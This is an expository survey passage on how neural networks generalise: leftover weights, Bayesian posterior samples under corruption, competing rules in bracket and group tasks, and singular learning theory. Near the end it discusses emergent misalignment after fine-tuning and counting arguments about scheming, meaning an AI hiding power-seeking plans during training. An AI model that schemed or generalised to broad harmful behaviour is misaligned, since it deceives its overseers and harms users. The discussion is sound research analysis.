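The two kinds of model differ greatly in redundancy. In the teacher-student perceptron, exactly one weight setting equals the teacher, so p is 2^−N and the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues gives no reduction in the number of training examples needed. In ordinary networks, setting weights to zero can remove the effect of unneeded units, but in the binary networks every weight is +1 or −1. Two units could still cancel each other, but in the large layer of the base network all 1,176 of their incoming weights would have to match. Results for binary networks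 may therefore underestimate how well random solutions do in networks with continuous weights.

In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, full-batch training was more accurate in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the noise from small batches does not explain the advantage of training. The advantage does not depend on plain SGD either. Training with Adam still gave better solutions than random sampling, although Scherlis and Belrose suggest that optimisers like Adam partly undo the architecture's bias towards simple functions. The loss is a more likely cause, because it keeps falling as margins grow, even after the network has fitted every example, whereas the flat measure gives equal weight to solutions that barely fit and solutions with large margins.

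## How do typical and trained solutions differ when the inputs change?

The differences are clearest when new inputs vary in directions where the training inputs did not. The training data don't constrain the weights for those directions, so a typical solution has random weights there, while training usually leaves them small. The closest direct test compared how well samples from a Bayesian posterior and ordinarily trained networks performed on corrupted images. The samples did much worse on noisy images, although their average beat a single trained network under a few other changes.

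### Weights that never affect the training outputs

In a hypothetical example, a teacher perceptron has 1,000 weights, each +1 or −1, and every training input is zero in its last 500 coordinates. Two students have learned the teacher's first 500 weights exactly. The last 500 weights never affect an output during training, so every setting of them fits equally well. A student drawn uniformly from the binary solutions has a random sign at each of these weights. A student with continuous weights that starts at zero and learns by gradient descent leaves them at zero.

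Both students are always right on new inputs like those in training. Now suppose the new inputs vary equally in all 1,000 coordinates. About half of the typical student's last 500 weights agree with the teacher's, so their contributions to the dot product cancel and the overlap is 500/1,000. The zero-start student has the same dot product with the teacher but a shorter weight vector, so its overlap is higher. The table also covers a second teacher, which ignores the last 500 coordinates.

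| Teacher | Student | Overlap with the teacher | Error on the new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 1,000 coordinates | Typical | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| Uses all 1,000 coordinates | Zero start | 0.71 | 1/4 |
| Uses only the first 500 | Typical | 0.71 | 1/4 |
| Uses only the first 500 | Zero start | 1 | 0 |

Leaving an unknown weight at zero is better than guessing it. The student that starts at zero equals the average of all typical students. Averaging improved predictions on ordinary test data for a similar reason.

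The zero-start student is extremely rare among continuous students. If the last 500 weights are independent standard Gaussians, the probability that the vector they form is at most a tenth of its usual length is below 10^−390.

### Error when the covariance changes

The overlap formula for the test error assumes that inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix S, the weighted sums of a student w and a teacher v are still jointly Gaussian, but their correlation now depends on S. The error becomes

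ε = arccos( wᵀSv / √(wᵀSw × vᵀSv) ) / π.

The fraction is an overlap that weights each direction by the inputs' variance along it. Directions without variance get no weight, so both students are perfect on inputs like the training ones.

In the illustration, let the first 500 coordinates have variance 1 and the last 500 have variance s. The formula then gives these errors:

| s | Teacher uses all: typical | Teacher uses all: zero start | Teacher uses first half: typical | Teacher uses first half: zero start |
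|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 4.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 13.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 47.1% | 40.3% | 40.3% | 0% |

When s is small, the error grows with the square root of s, so a little variance in a new direction increases it a lot. At s = 0.01, the new coordinates vary a tenth as much as the old ones, and the typical student already misclassifies 3% to 5% of the inputs.

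### Training from random starting weights

Gradient training doesn't always end at the zero-start student, because weights that never affect the training loss keep their starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, 2017) calls the directions of these weights a "frozen subspace" and concludes that low test error requires small starting weights when a network has about as many weights as examples, or more.

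If the starting weights in the illustration are random signs of size 1, a student trained without weight decay makes the same errors as the typical one, 1/3 and 1/4 for the two teachers. If they are a tenth of that size, the errors are 25.2% and 3.2%, close to those of the zero-start student. In this illustration, the errors depend on the size of the leftover weights, regardless of whether those weights come from a random draw or from training. *Minnorm training* (2018) supports this with an algorithm that shrinks weights in the frozen directions. In deep linear networks, the size of the starting weights affected the test error of ordinary gradient descent but not that of this algorithm.

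Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the leftover weights can also be a weakness in nonlinear networks. They studied a network with one hidden layer, trained only the weights into that layer, and assumed that the training inputs lie in a linear subspace. With high probability, a change to the input perpendicular to this subspace, constructed from the leftover starting weights, can flip the network's output. If the unused directions are a fixed fraction of all directions, the length of this change grows much more slowly than the length of the input as the number of input coordinates increases.

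The proof requires many more unused directions than hidden units, about 4,000 for a network with ten hidden units and 10,000 input coordinates. Real images do leave many directions almost unused. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance. The proof concerns deliberately chosen changes, and random noise of the same length would usually do less harm. Melamed and colleagues also showed that starting with smaller weights, or penalising the squared weights strongly enough, makes the network more robust to these deliberate changes.

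### Posterior samples on corrupted images

For larger image networks, the closest available substitute for a typical solution is a sample from the Bayesian posterior. The posterior has the form ρ(w)e^(−L(w)) given in the previous section, where ρ is the prior and L here is the total training loss.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), described earlier as hybrid Monte Carlo, can draw such samples. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied it to a 20-layer network with a Gaussian prior and 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10 in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* Each sample took about 70,000 gradient calculations over the full training set. Three separate runs, or chains, produced 720 samples and used as much computation as about 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

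They then averaged the samples' predictions and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, the test images with corruptions such as noise and blur at five intensities. In the table, a deep ensemble averages the predictions of 50 separately trained networks. SGLD is a sampling method that needs less computation and adds random noise to SGD.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
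|---|---|---|
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD average | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| HMC average | 89.6% | 70.9% |

On ordinary images, the HMC average was six percentage points more accurate than a single trained network. It lost this lead on corrupted images, and at high corruption intensities the single network did better. On the most strongly pixelated images, for example, the HMC average reached 44% accuracy and the single network reached 69%.

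Comparing single networks is more relevant, because an average of 720 networks is not a typical solution. Izmailov and colleagues did this with a small fully connected network trained on MNIST digits. Under strong Gaussian noise, the network trained with SGD had an accuracy of nearly 60%, while a single HMC sample had only about 20%, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Why the posterior samples fail

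*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to the unused directions. (Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the correct answer for each input the same.) Some pixels near the edge of the MNIST images are black in every training image, so the network multiplies their weights by zero throughout training. If the prior treats those weights as independent of the others, their posterior is exactly the prior. Each HMC sample therefore has random weights there, and noise in the border pixels passes through them into the rest of the network. Ordinary training with weight decay moves the same weights to zero.

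The argument extends from single pixels to any direction in which the training inputs don't vary. Rotating the coordinates can turn this direction into a single coordinate without changing an independent Gaussian prior, so the direction acts like a black pixel.

Averaging the samples would solve the problem in a linear model because the random contributions cancel, but they don't cancel in a ReLU network. Suppose a hidden unit has a learned sum of −1, so it outputs zero. If the unused directions add a random amount with standard deviation 1, the unit's average output over many samples is 0.08. With standard deviation 3, it is 0.76. Drawing more samples doesn't remove this shift. On brightened digits, accuracy was 22.3% with 100 samples and 23.4% with 1,200.

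The next table gives accuracies for the fully connected digit network.

| Test images | Ordinary training with weight decay | Average of HMC samples |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| Outlines only | 68.0% | 63.3% |

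The best evidence for the explanation is a test in which Izmailov and colleagues added noise only along chosen directions. When they added it along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, it hurt the posterior average but hardly affected the trained network. When they added it along the 50 directions in which the images varied most, the two were about equally robust. If the posterior samples were generally less robust to noise, the posterior average would have done worse in both cases.

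Convolutional networks apply the same small filter to every patch of an image, so their behaviour on changed inputs depends on which directions the training patches leave unused. Moving a digit sideways doesn't change the patches much, and the posterior average stayed accurate. Gaussian noise adds variance in every direction and reduced accuracy much more. Brightness and fog cause a separate problem, because adding a constant to every pixel shifts a filter's output by that constant times the sum of its weights, which can push a ReLU unit to zero everywhere. With one of the priors tested, the posterior average did no better than guessing on these images, while an ensemble of ten trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

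Experiments on starting weights are consistent with the linear illustration. When Izmailov and colleagues trained the fully connected network without weight decay, smaller starting weights made it more robust to most corruptions. With small starting weights, leaving out weight decay did little harm. The advantage of training therefore depends on leftover weights being small, which gradient descent alone doesn't guarantee.

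Unused directions may also explain part of the gap on ordinary test data, because a small training set leaves unused some directions that ordinary test images use. With 50 training digits, the HMC average reached 53.4% accuracy and ordinary training reached 66.4%. With 100 digits, they reached 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 they were practically equal. Pakman and colleagues saw the gap narrow in a similar way for typical solutions with binary weights.

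### Changing the prior

If random weights in unused directions cause the errors, a prior that keeps those weights small should reduce them. Izmailov and colleagues proposed such a prior, called EmpCov, for the weights of the first layer. It is a Gaussian with covariance

aΣ + bI,

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, a sets the overall scale and b is a small positive number. In an unused direction, Σ contributes nothing and the variance is only b.

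In the linear illustration, setting a = 1 and b = 0.0001 gives the last 500 weights a typical size of 0.01. If the teacher ignores the last half of the coordinates, a typical student then errs on 0.3% of inputs that use all coordinates equally, compared with 25% before. The new prior makes robust students typical without changing which students fit the training data, so whether typical solutions are fragile depends on the prior.

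For a convolutional network on noisy digits, the EmpCov prior raised the accuracy of the posterior average from 32.7% to 58.3%. It hardly helped with brightness or fog, where a prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights small worked much better. On CIFAR-10 images with changed contrast, the posterior average still did worse than ordinary training. EmpCov also assumes that input directions with more variance are more useful. Izmailov and colleagues point out that if digits appear on varied wallpaper, most of the variance may come from the wallpaper rather than the digits.

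Priors that ignore the training inputs helped less. Laplace and Student-t priors, which allow more very large weights than a Gaussian does, improved the results for some corruptions but not for Gaussian noise, brightness or fog. This is consistent with the explanation, since these priors also leave the weights in unused directions random.

### Later tests and contrary results

Later work has confirmed the weakness, partly with the same samples. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) took publicly available HMC samples and adjusted how the sampled networks process new images, so that the images' spatial correlations match those of the training data. This greatly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C without changing the sampled weights. The method needs corrupted inputs at test time to measure their correlations, so it solves an easier problem than EmpCov.

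*Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) also found that HMC performed worst overall on CIFAR-10-C. The paper's new sampler, whose predictions on ordinary images resemble HMC's, was competitive under mild corruption but fell behind as the corruption grew. Deep ensembles outperformed it at every intensity.

Closeness to HMC does not fully explain how accurate a method is on corrupted images. In the 2021 comparison on CIFAR-10, SGLD agreed with HMC on more ordinary test images than a single SGD network did, yet it was the most accurate method on corrupted ones. SGLD also adds noise in the unused directions, so the random-weights explanation doesn't obviously account for its success.

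Other remedies change how the model represents uncertainty. *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) learns one setting of the weights and multiplies the hidden units by random numbers, which acts like perturbing the training data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the prior depend on the new input, so the model is less certain far from the training data. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) samples from an approximate posterior and reports competitive results for digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and for some corruptions of CIFAR-10. These methods show that Bayesian averaging can be robust, but they provide little evidence about typical solutions under an ordinary Gaussian prior.

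In two of the 2021 experiments, posterior averages beat a single trained network. One tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on a related set of photographs, STL-10. The other added ten pixels to the training digits that revealed the correct label, then tested the networks on digits without those pixels. On this digit test, a convolutional network reached 64.3% with HMC and 48.6% with ordinary training. EmpCov didn't help, because the misleading pixels varied strongly during training. The result depends on whether the network learned to use those pixels or to recognize the digit, and has little to do with unused directions. An ensemble of trained networks did better than HMC on STL-10 and, with the convolutional network, on the digit test (73.0%), so some of the benefit probably came from averaging. With a fully connected network on the digit test, HMC reached 90.8%, ahead of both the ensemble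 and the single trained network at 88.7%.

### Are posterior samples typical solutions?

Posterior samples resemble typical solutions most closely in the unused directions. When a network has many weights, nearly all draws from a Gaussian prior have almost the same length, so they behave like points drawn uniformly from a sphere. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Izmailov and colleagues found that most individual weights varied about as much across posterior samples as they do under the prior.

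Posterior samples are less like solutions because the posterior permits some training error. Where the loss is roughly quadratic, each direction that the data constrain adds about half a unit to the total training loss on average. With 50,000 training images, 10,000 such directions would add about 0.1 per image. Izmailov and colleagues report that HMC samples fit the training data less well than SGD solutions, and suggest that this explains the samples' poor robustness.

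They tested this by sampling at a temperature of 0.001, which means raising the posterior density to the power 1,000. The samples then matched SGD on noisy digits. But lowering the temperature also divides the spread of the weights in unused directions by about 32. In the linear illustration, that smaller spread alone would reduce the typical student's error from 25% to 1% if the teacher ignores the last half of the coordinates. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the effect of a poor fit from that of random leftover weights. The test with noise along chosen directions is better evidence for the effect of leftover weights.

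HMC may also have missed parts of the posterior. The three chains gave similar predictions for most test images, but the distributions of some weights clearly differed between chains. On corrupted images, one chain agreed with the average of the other two only 86% of the time, compared with 94% on ordinary images. Agreement on ordinary images therefore doesn't reliably show that the samples represent the posterior's behaviour on other inputs. Pakman, Yang and their colleagues selected networks directly by training accuracy or loss, but tested them only on ordinary data.

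## When two rules fit the data equally, what decides which one a network uses?

Experiments have linked the choice of rule to the random seed, the depth of the network, weight decay and the variety of the training data, and no single factor decides it. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of learning, predicts that when two rules fit equally well, the one with more volume in weight space is favoured. But this prediction concerns a learner that averages over all solutions, and the most direct experiment couldn't separate the effect of volume from that of training loss.

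The leftover weights described earlier mostly add noise to a network's outputs. Two networks can also differ more systematically. They may fit the same data with different rules, and each may apply its own rule consistently to inputs where the rules disagree.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

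The copies differed far more on pairs of sentences that share all their words but not their meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%. A copy that scores 0% consistently treats shared words as proof that one sentence implies the other.

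In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. Networks can also fail because the wrong rule fits the training data better. If doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, a classifier that uses the marks does better on ordinary test data, so every training run should learn to use them. Runs that fail in different ways suggest instead that several rules fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences between runs with different random seeds in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

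Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found this difference in weight space. They measured the loss on ordinary data along straight lines between pairs of the copies that McCoy and colleagues had trained. The loss rose little between copies that relied on shared words, or between copies that handled the swaps better, but it rose more between copies of different kinds. Grouping the copies by how much the loss rose between them gave two clusters. The copies in the larger cluster took sentence structure into account, while those in the smaller one treated each sentence as an unordered set of words. A second task, recognising paraphrased questions, also produced two clusters.

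Reordered hidden units are an unlikely cause of these barriers because all copies started from the same pretrained weights. On the paraphrase task, copies near the centre of a cluster became more firmly separated from the other cluster as training continued, so longer training would not have changed their rule. However, the two rules didn't fit equally well, since the clusters of sentence classifiers also differed in accuracy on ordinary data.

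### Counting or nesting brackets

A synthetic task can make two rules fit the training data exactly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, used a task in which a network must accept or reject strings of brackets. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The string `(())` satisfies both rules, `)(` satisfies only the counting rule, and `((()` satisfies neither.

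The training data contained only strings on which the two rules agree. About 16% of random strings of 20 brackets satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule, so the data fit both rules only because the researchers left such strings out. They used 1,000 of these strings as unfamiliar inputs.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report how 270 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, treated unfamiliar strings. They trained transformers with one to three layers, using three levels of weight decay, five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary data.

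| Layers | Counting rule on every string | Nesting rule on at least 90% | Accepts if the first bracket opens | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | 18 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 72 |

The counting rule requires only two totals, while the nesting rule requires a running total at every position and a check that it never falls below zero. This may be why no one-layer transformer learned the nesting rule. LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal state, all tended towards nesting.

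Li and colleagues conclude that networks fall into distinct groups according to the rule they follow. The table supports this for one-layer networks, but many of the deeper networks followed neither rule closely, and only three of the 270 followed the nesting rule on every unfamiliar string.

The 18 networks that judged unfamiliar strings by the first bracket are surprising because that rule doesn't fit the training data. It gives the wrong answer on half of the strings that a network should reject, so these networks must have used something else on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket rule was left over from early training, and that later training suppressed it only on strings like those in the data. A network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs therefore need not come from any rule that fits the data.

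All 18 had trained without weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned to count. Weight decay also favoured counting in three-layer networks, but nesting in two-layer ones. If weight decay selects the simpler rule, then which rule is simpler must depend on the architecture.

Changing only the random seed for either the starting weights or the data order also changed accuracy on the unfamiliar strings, often by more than 10 percentage points and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. The two seeds had similar effects.

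Li and colleagues could partly predict which rule a network followed without testing it on unfamiliar strings. They looked for attention heads (components that control which parts of the input a network uses) that singled out positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. But 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head. Disabling one kind of head made networks follow the nesting rule more closely, so a head can indicate which rule a network follows without helping to carry it out.

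### Difficulty and variety of the data

Later work suggests that random seeds matter most when a rule is barely learnable. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) trained networks to generate examples that obey a parity rule, which becomes harder to learn as it involves more bits. With groups of four bits, all runs learned the rule at about the same time. With six, two of three runs of one architecture learned it after about 100,000 steps, while the third began to memorise the training examples instead. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

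The variety of the training data can also determine which rule a network uses. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), networks could solve the training task with an abstract rule or by remembering which tokens (words or symbols) appeared in which role. Both methods fitted the data when each token always had the same role. When the test reversed the roles, networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, and those with a larger vocabulary succeeded. A larger vocabulary makes the list of associations longer but leaves the rule unchanged, so the networks may have learned whichever method required less storage.

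Picking the best of several seeds with an extra test doesn't always solve the problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that no small change to an input alters a network's answer. For digit classifiers, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, but for classifiers of frost on Mars, the correlation between seeds' scores on the two test sets was as low as 0.31.

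### Two multiplication tables

Multiplication in finite groups gives an even clearer case of two competing rules. A group is a set with a multiplication that obeys a few laws, so its multiplication table is a rule for combining any two elements. The group S4 consists of the 24 ways to reorder four objects. The group A4 × Z2 also has 24 elements, each pairing one of the 12 reorderings that take an even number of swaps with a 0 or a 1.

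One can also write every element of S4 as such a pair, with the 1 meaning "also swap the first two objects". In both groups, the product of (g, a) and (h, b) has second entry a + b, with 1 + 1 = 0. If a is 0, the first entry is gh in both groups. If a is 1, it is still gh in A4 × Z2, but in S4 it is g times the reordering that results from swapping the first two objects, applying h and swapping them back. That reordering equals h for two of the 12 possible h, so the tables agree on 336 of the 576 products.

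Researchers trained 10,000 small networks with one hidden layer on only the products where the groups S4 and A4 × Z2 agree. They used all the examples at every step, so the outcome depended only on the starting weights. Of these networks, 6.5% learned the whole table of S4, 0.5% learned that of A4 × Z2, and 93% learned neither. Each of the 240 missing products has 24 possible answers, so about 10^331 complete tables fit the training data. Random guessing would therefore produce one of these two tables far less often than the 7% of runs that did.

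Other pairs of groups gave different results. With S5 and A5 × Z2, which have 120 elements each, about 4 of 100 networks learned S5 and 6 learned A5 × Z2, too few to show a preference. For two groups with 96 elements that agree on 75% of products, networks learned only the one in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. This suggests a preference for simpler groups, but the researchers found no measure of a group's complexity that always predicted which one networks would learn.

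Ordinary test data could not have revealed these differences. Every network trained on a random 60% of the products that S5 and A5 × Z2 share also got the other 40% right, whether or not it had learned either group.

To find out when a network settles on a group, the researchers added small random changes to its weights at different stages of training and then continued training. The outcome became stable well before the network's answers on the missing products showed which group it would learn. However, networks sometimes lost part of a rule they had already learned. The researchers trained networks on a random sample of all products in S5 until the networks knew the whole table, then continued training on only the products that S5 shares with A5 × Z2. About 7% of the networks partly lost the S5 table while still getting every shared product right.

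### What volume predicts

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses the learning coefficient λ to predict which solutions dominate. As explained earlier, the volume of weights whose loss is within c of the minimum is roughly proportional to c^λ. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner gives little weight to settings whose average loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum. Setting c to 1/n shows that the region around a solution with training loss L has a posterior weight roughly proportional to

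e^(−nL) × n^(−λ).

Suppose two rules have the same loss and coefficients of 10 and 12. With a million examples, the first rule's region has (10⁶)² = 10¹² times the weight of the second's. But a loss difference of only 0.00003 per example in favour of the second rule would cancel this advantage.

In the group experiment, the coefficients were partly consistent with the theory. Networks that learned S4 were 13 times as common as those that learned A4 × Z2 and tended to have lower coefficients. In the larger S5 experiment, the coefficient dropped sharply as a network learned either group.

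However, the networks that learned neither group were the most common and typically had the highest coefficients. They may occupy so many separate regions that their total volume is large, or volume may not determine which region training reaches. Many of these networks had low coefficients, though, so a low coefficient didn't guarantee that a network had learned a group.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the coefficient from that of the training loss, because both were typically lowest for S4 and they were highly correlated across networks. With 336 training examples, a difference in loss of 0.035 per example changes the posterior weight as much as a difference of 2 in the coefficient. Training may have favoured S4 because its region has more volume, or because networks with weights of a given size can fit the data more closely using its table. Distinguishing these explanations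 would require two rules where the one with the lower coefficient has the higher loss.

Another limitation is that the coefficient depends only on the training distribution. Weights that don't affect the training outputs don't raise it, even if they affect outputs on other inputs. A single region with a low coefficient can therefore contain networks that disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

### A bound without identically distributed data

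Lucius Bushnaq's post *From SLT to AIT* (2025) gives a related bound that holds even if the inputs change. It compares a Bayesian learner with any fixed network, the reference, and measures error in bits, so that giving the correct label a probability of 1/2 costs one bit. For n examples,

total error of the learner ≤ total error of the reference + C + nε.

Here ε is a tolerance that one can choose freely, and C is the cost in bits of specifying the reference:

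C = log₂(total volume of weight space / volume of settings that match the reference within ε).

The bound assumes a prior that is uniform over a limited region, so the total volume is finite. The proof also works for other priors, such as Gaussians. A setting of the weights matches the reference only if its log-probabilities are within ε of the reference's on every possible input, whereas the learning coefficient depends on an average over the training inputs.

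The proof starts from the matching settings, which make up a fraction 2^(−C) of the prior and each predict every label almost as well as the reference does. The probability a Bayesian learner assigns to the whole sequence of labels is an average over the prior, so it is at least 2^(−C) times the probability the matching settings give it.

The teacher in the earlier perceptron example has 1,000 binary weights, so specifying it takes 1,000 bits. The training data determine only half of the weights. The learner makes 500 bits of error in total while it learns those, and the bound then allows another 500 bits once the unused coordinates start to vary.

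The learner can also start with the wrong rule. Suppose the correct rule takes 300 bits to describe, a wrong rule takes 200, and both fit the training data. The learner then favours the wrong rule by a factor of 2^100. If each rule assigns 99% probability to its own answer, the learner needs about 15 unfamiliar examples on which the rules disagree before it favours the correct one. It gets nearly all of those examples wrong, but the bound still holds because it limits total error and gives no guarantee about the first unfamiliar inputs.

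The learner also needs to see the correct label after each prediction, whereas a network with fixed weights would keep making the same mistake. The bound doesn't cover SGD, and nobody yet knows how to measure C for real networks. Bushnaq suggests that the sampling methods used to estimate the learning coefficient might also work for C.

### Does a low coefficient mean a simple rule?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argues that the theory can't explain why neural networks generalise, because a function can have a low learning coefficient without being simple. His example is a polynomial learner whose constant term is a single weight and whose coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five weights. Both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit the data point (1, 1). Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, because many combinations of the five weights give the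 same product.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied that he wasn't sure this was true of the example. In fact, both solutions have a coefficient of 1/2 on that single data point. The weight for the constant term always changes the prediction directly, so the loss rises quadratically at both solutions.

But Murfet accepted the general point, and a simpler example shows it is right. Suppose a learner has one weight w and a loss of w²(1 − w)⁴, and computes a simple function at w = 0 and a complicated one at w = 1. The learning coefficients at these points are 1/2 and 1/4, so with a million examples the complicated function has roughly 30 times the posterior weight of the simple one. Whether volume favours simple rules therefore depends on how the architecture maps weights to functions.

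Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can predict well at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. The theory does reduce this second question to why the networks' loss, learning coefficient and singular fluctuation (a related quantity) are low. Skalse agreed that his criticism concerned the second question.

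Skalse's explanation is that simple functions have exponentially more weight settings than complex ones, and that SGD approximately samples from the settings that fit the data. Pakman and colleagues showed with binary networks that the second claim doesn't always hold. Even where it does, a preference for simple functions doesn't always determine which rule a network uses. In the bracket task, both rules are simple, and which one the network used depended on the number of layers.

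### Narrow or general misbehaviour after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished large language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. If the examples all contain bad financial advice, the model could learn to give bad advice only about money or to give harmful answers in general, and both rules would fit the examples. Models often learn the general rule, a result researchers call emergent misalignment.

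Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find the narrow solution by changing how the learning rate varied during training. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and looked for runs that fitted the examples at least as well but behaved better on other questions. They found no meaningful differences. In most cases, broad misbehaviour increased as the training loss fell. This experiment used one model and one data set, so it shows only that the narrow solution is hard to reach this way.

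Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. A plausible reason is that the narrow rule requires the same change in behaviour plus a condition for when to apply it. If the finding holds, this case resembles the group experiment, where one rule had several advantages and nobody could tell which of them mattered.

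The choice may also depend on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues could use a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterwards. They also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most down-voted answers caused more misbehaviour, but the most up-voted ones caused some too. Good answers don't teach a rule of being harmful, so part of the effect may come from the model losing its earlier safety training.

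*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in answer length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to remove the misbehaviour almost at once. After the researchers corrected for length, they could repeatedly make the model misbehave and then behave well again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad effect as still contested.

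### Counting arguments for scheming

Some AI safety researchers, including Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith, have used counting arguments about a more serious kind of misbehaviour called scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to hide plans to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that doesn't scheme must have one of a much smaller set of goals. If all these goals lead to equally good behaviour in training, the argument goes, training is more likely to produce a schemer.

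In Carlsmith's strict version of the counting argument, the probability of scheming is proportional to the number of goals that lead to it. In his "hazy" version, which he finds more convincing, the large number of such goals is only a reason to consider scheming seriously, unless there is a reason to think that training avoids those goals.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that by the same reasoning, neural networks should never generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than fit it, yet trained networks usually do well on new data. Some critics reply that engineers avoided this failure only after years of work on it, and that nobody has done the same work on scheming.

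The dispute is largely about which probability measure to use. The strict argument treats every goal as equally likely, and the parallel argument about generalisation treats every function as equally likely. Neither assumption amounts to a uniform measure over network weights, and neither describes what training does. In the group experiment, 7% of the networks found one of two tables out of 10^331 possible ones, which shows how misleading a count of functions can be.

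Counting weight settings could reverse the conclusion or strengthen it. Suppose a network with 1,000 binary weights could learn either one harmless goal or any of a million goals that lead to scheming. If the harmless goal fixes the values of 300 weights and each scheming goal fixes 350, the harmless goal has about a billion times as many weight settings as all the scheming goals together. If each scheming goal instead fixes only 290, the scheming goals together have about a billion times as many as the harmless one. Nobody knows how many weights either kind of goal would fix in a real network.

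Belrose and Pope's comparison therefore counts against the strict argument, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. A network that has only memorised its training data fails on ordinary test data, while a schemer would pass. Neural networks' success on such data is therefore evidence against memorisation, but little evidence either way about scheming. The bracket and group experiments are closer comparisons because ordinary test data can't distinguish their competing rules either. In those experiments, the number of rules of each kind didn't predict which kind the networks learned, and the learned rule changed with the architecture and the seed.

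## Do flat regions of weight space give better results under distribution shift?

Flatness doesn't reliably predict accuracy on shifted data. Some methods that find flat regions improve this accuracy, most clearly weight averaging, but much of that gain seems to come from averaging out differences between networks. When researchers compare many trained networks, the flatter ones are often no better on shifted data, and in one large collection they are consistently worse.

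### Stepping to the worst nearby point

If wide regions of solutions make a network robust, training methods that seek them should help when the inputs change. One such method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), mentioned earlier. As Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe it, each training step has four parts:

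1. Calculate the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by a fixed distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖. This is roughly the worst point within that distance.
3. Calculate the gradient at the new point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary descent step, using the gradient from step 3.

Each step needs two gradients instead of one, so training takes about twice as much computation.

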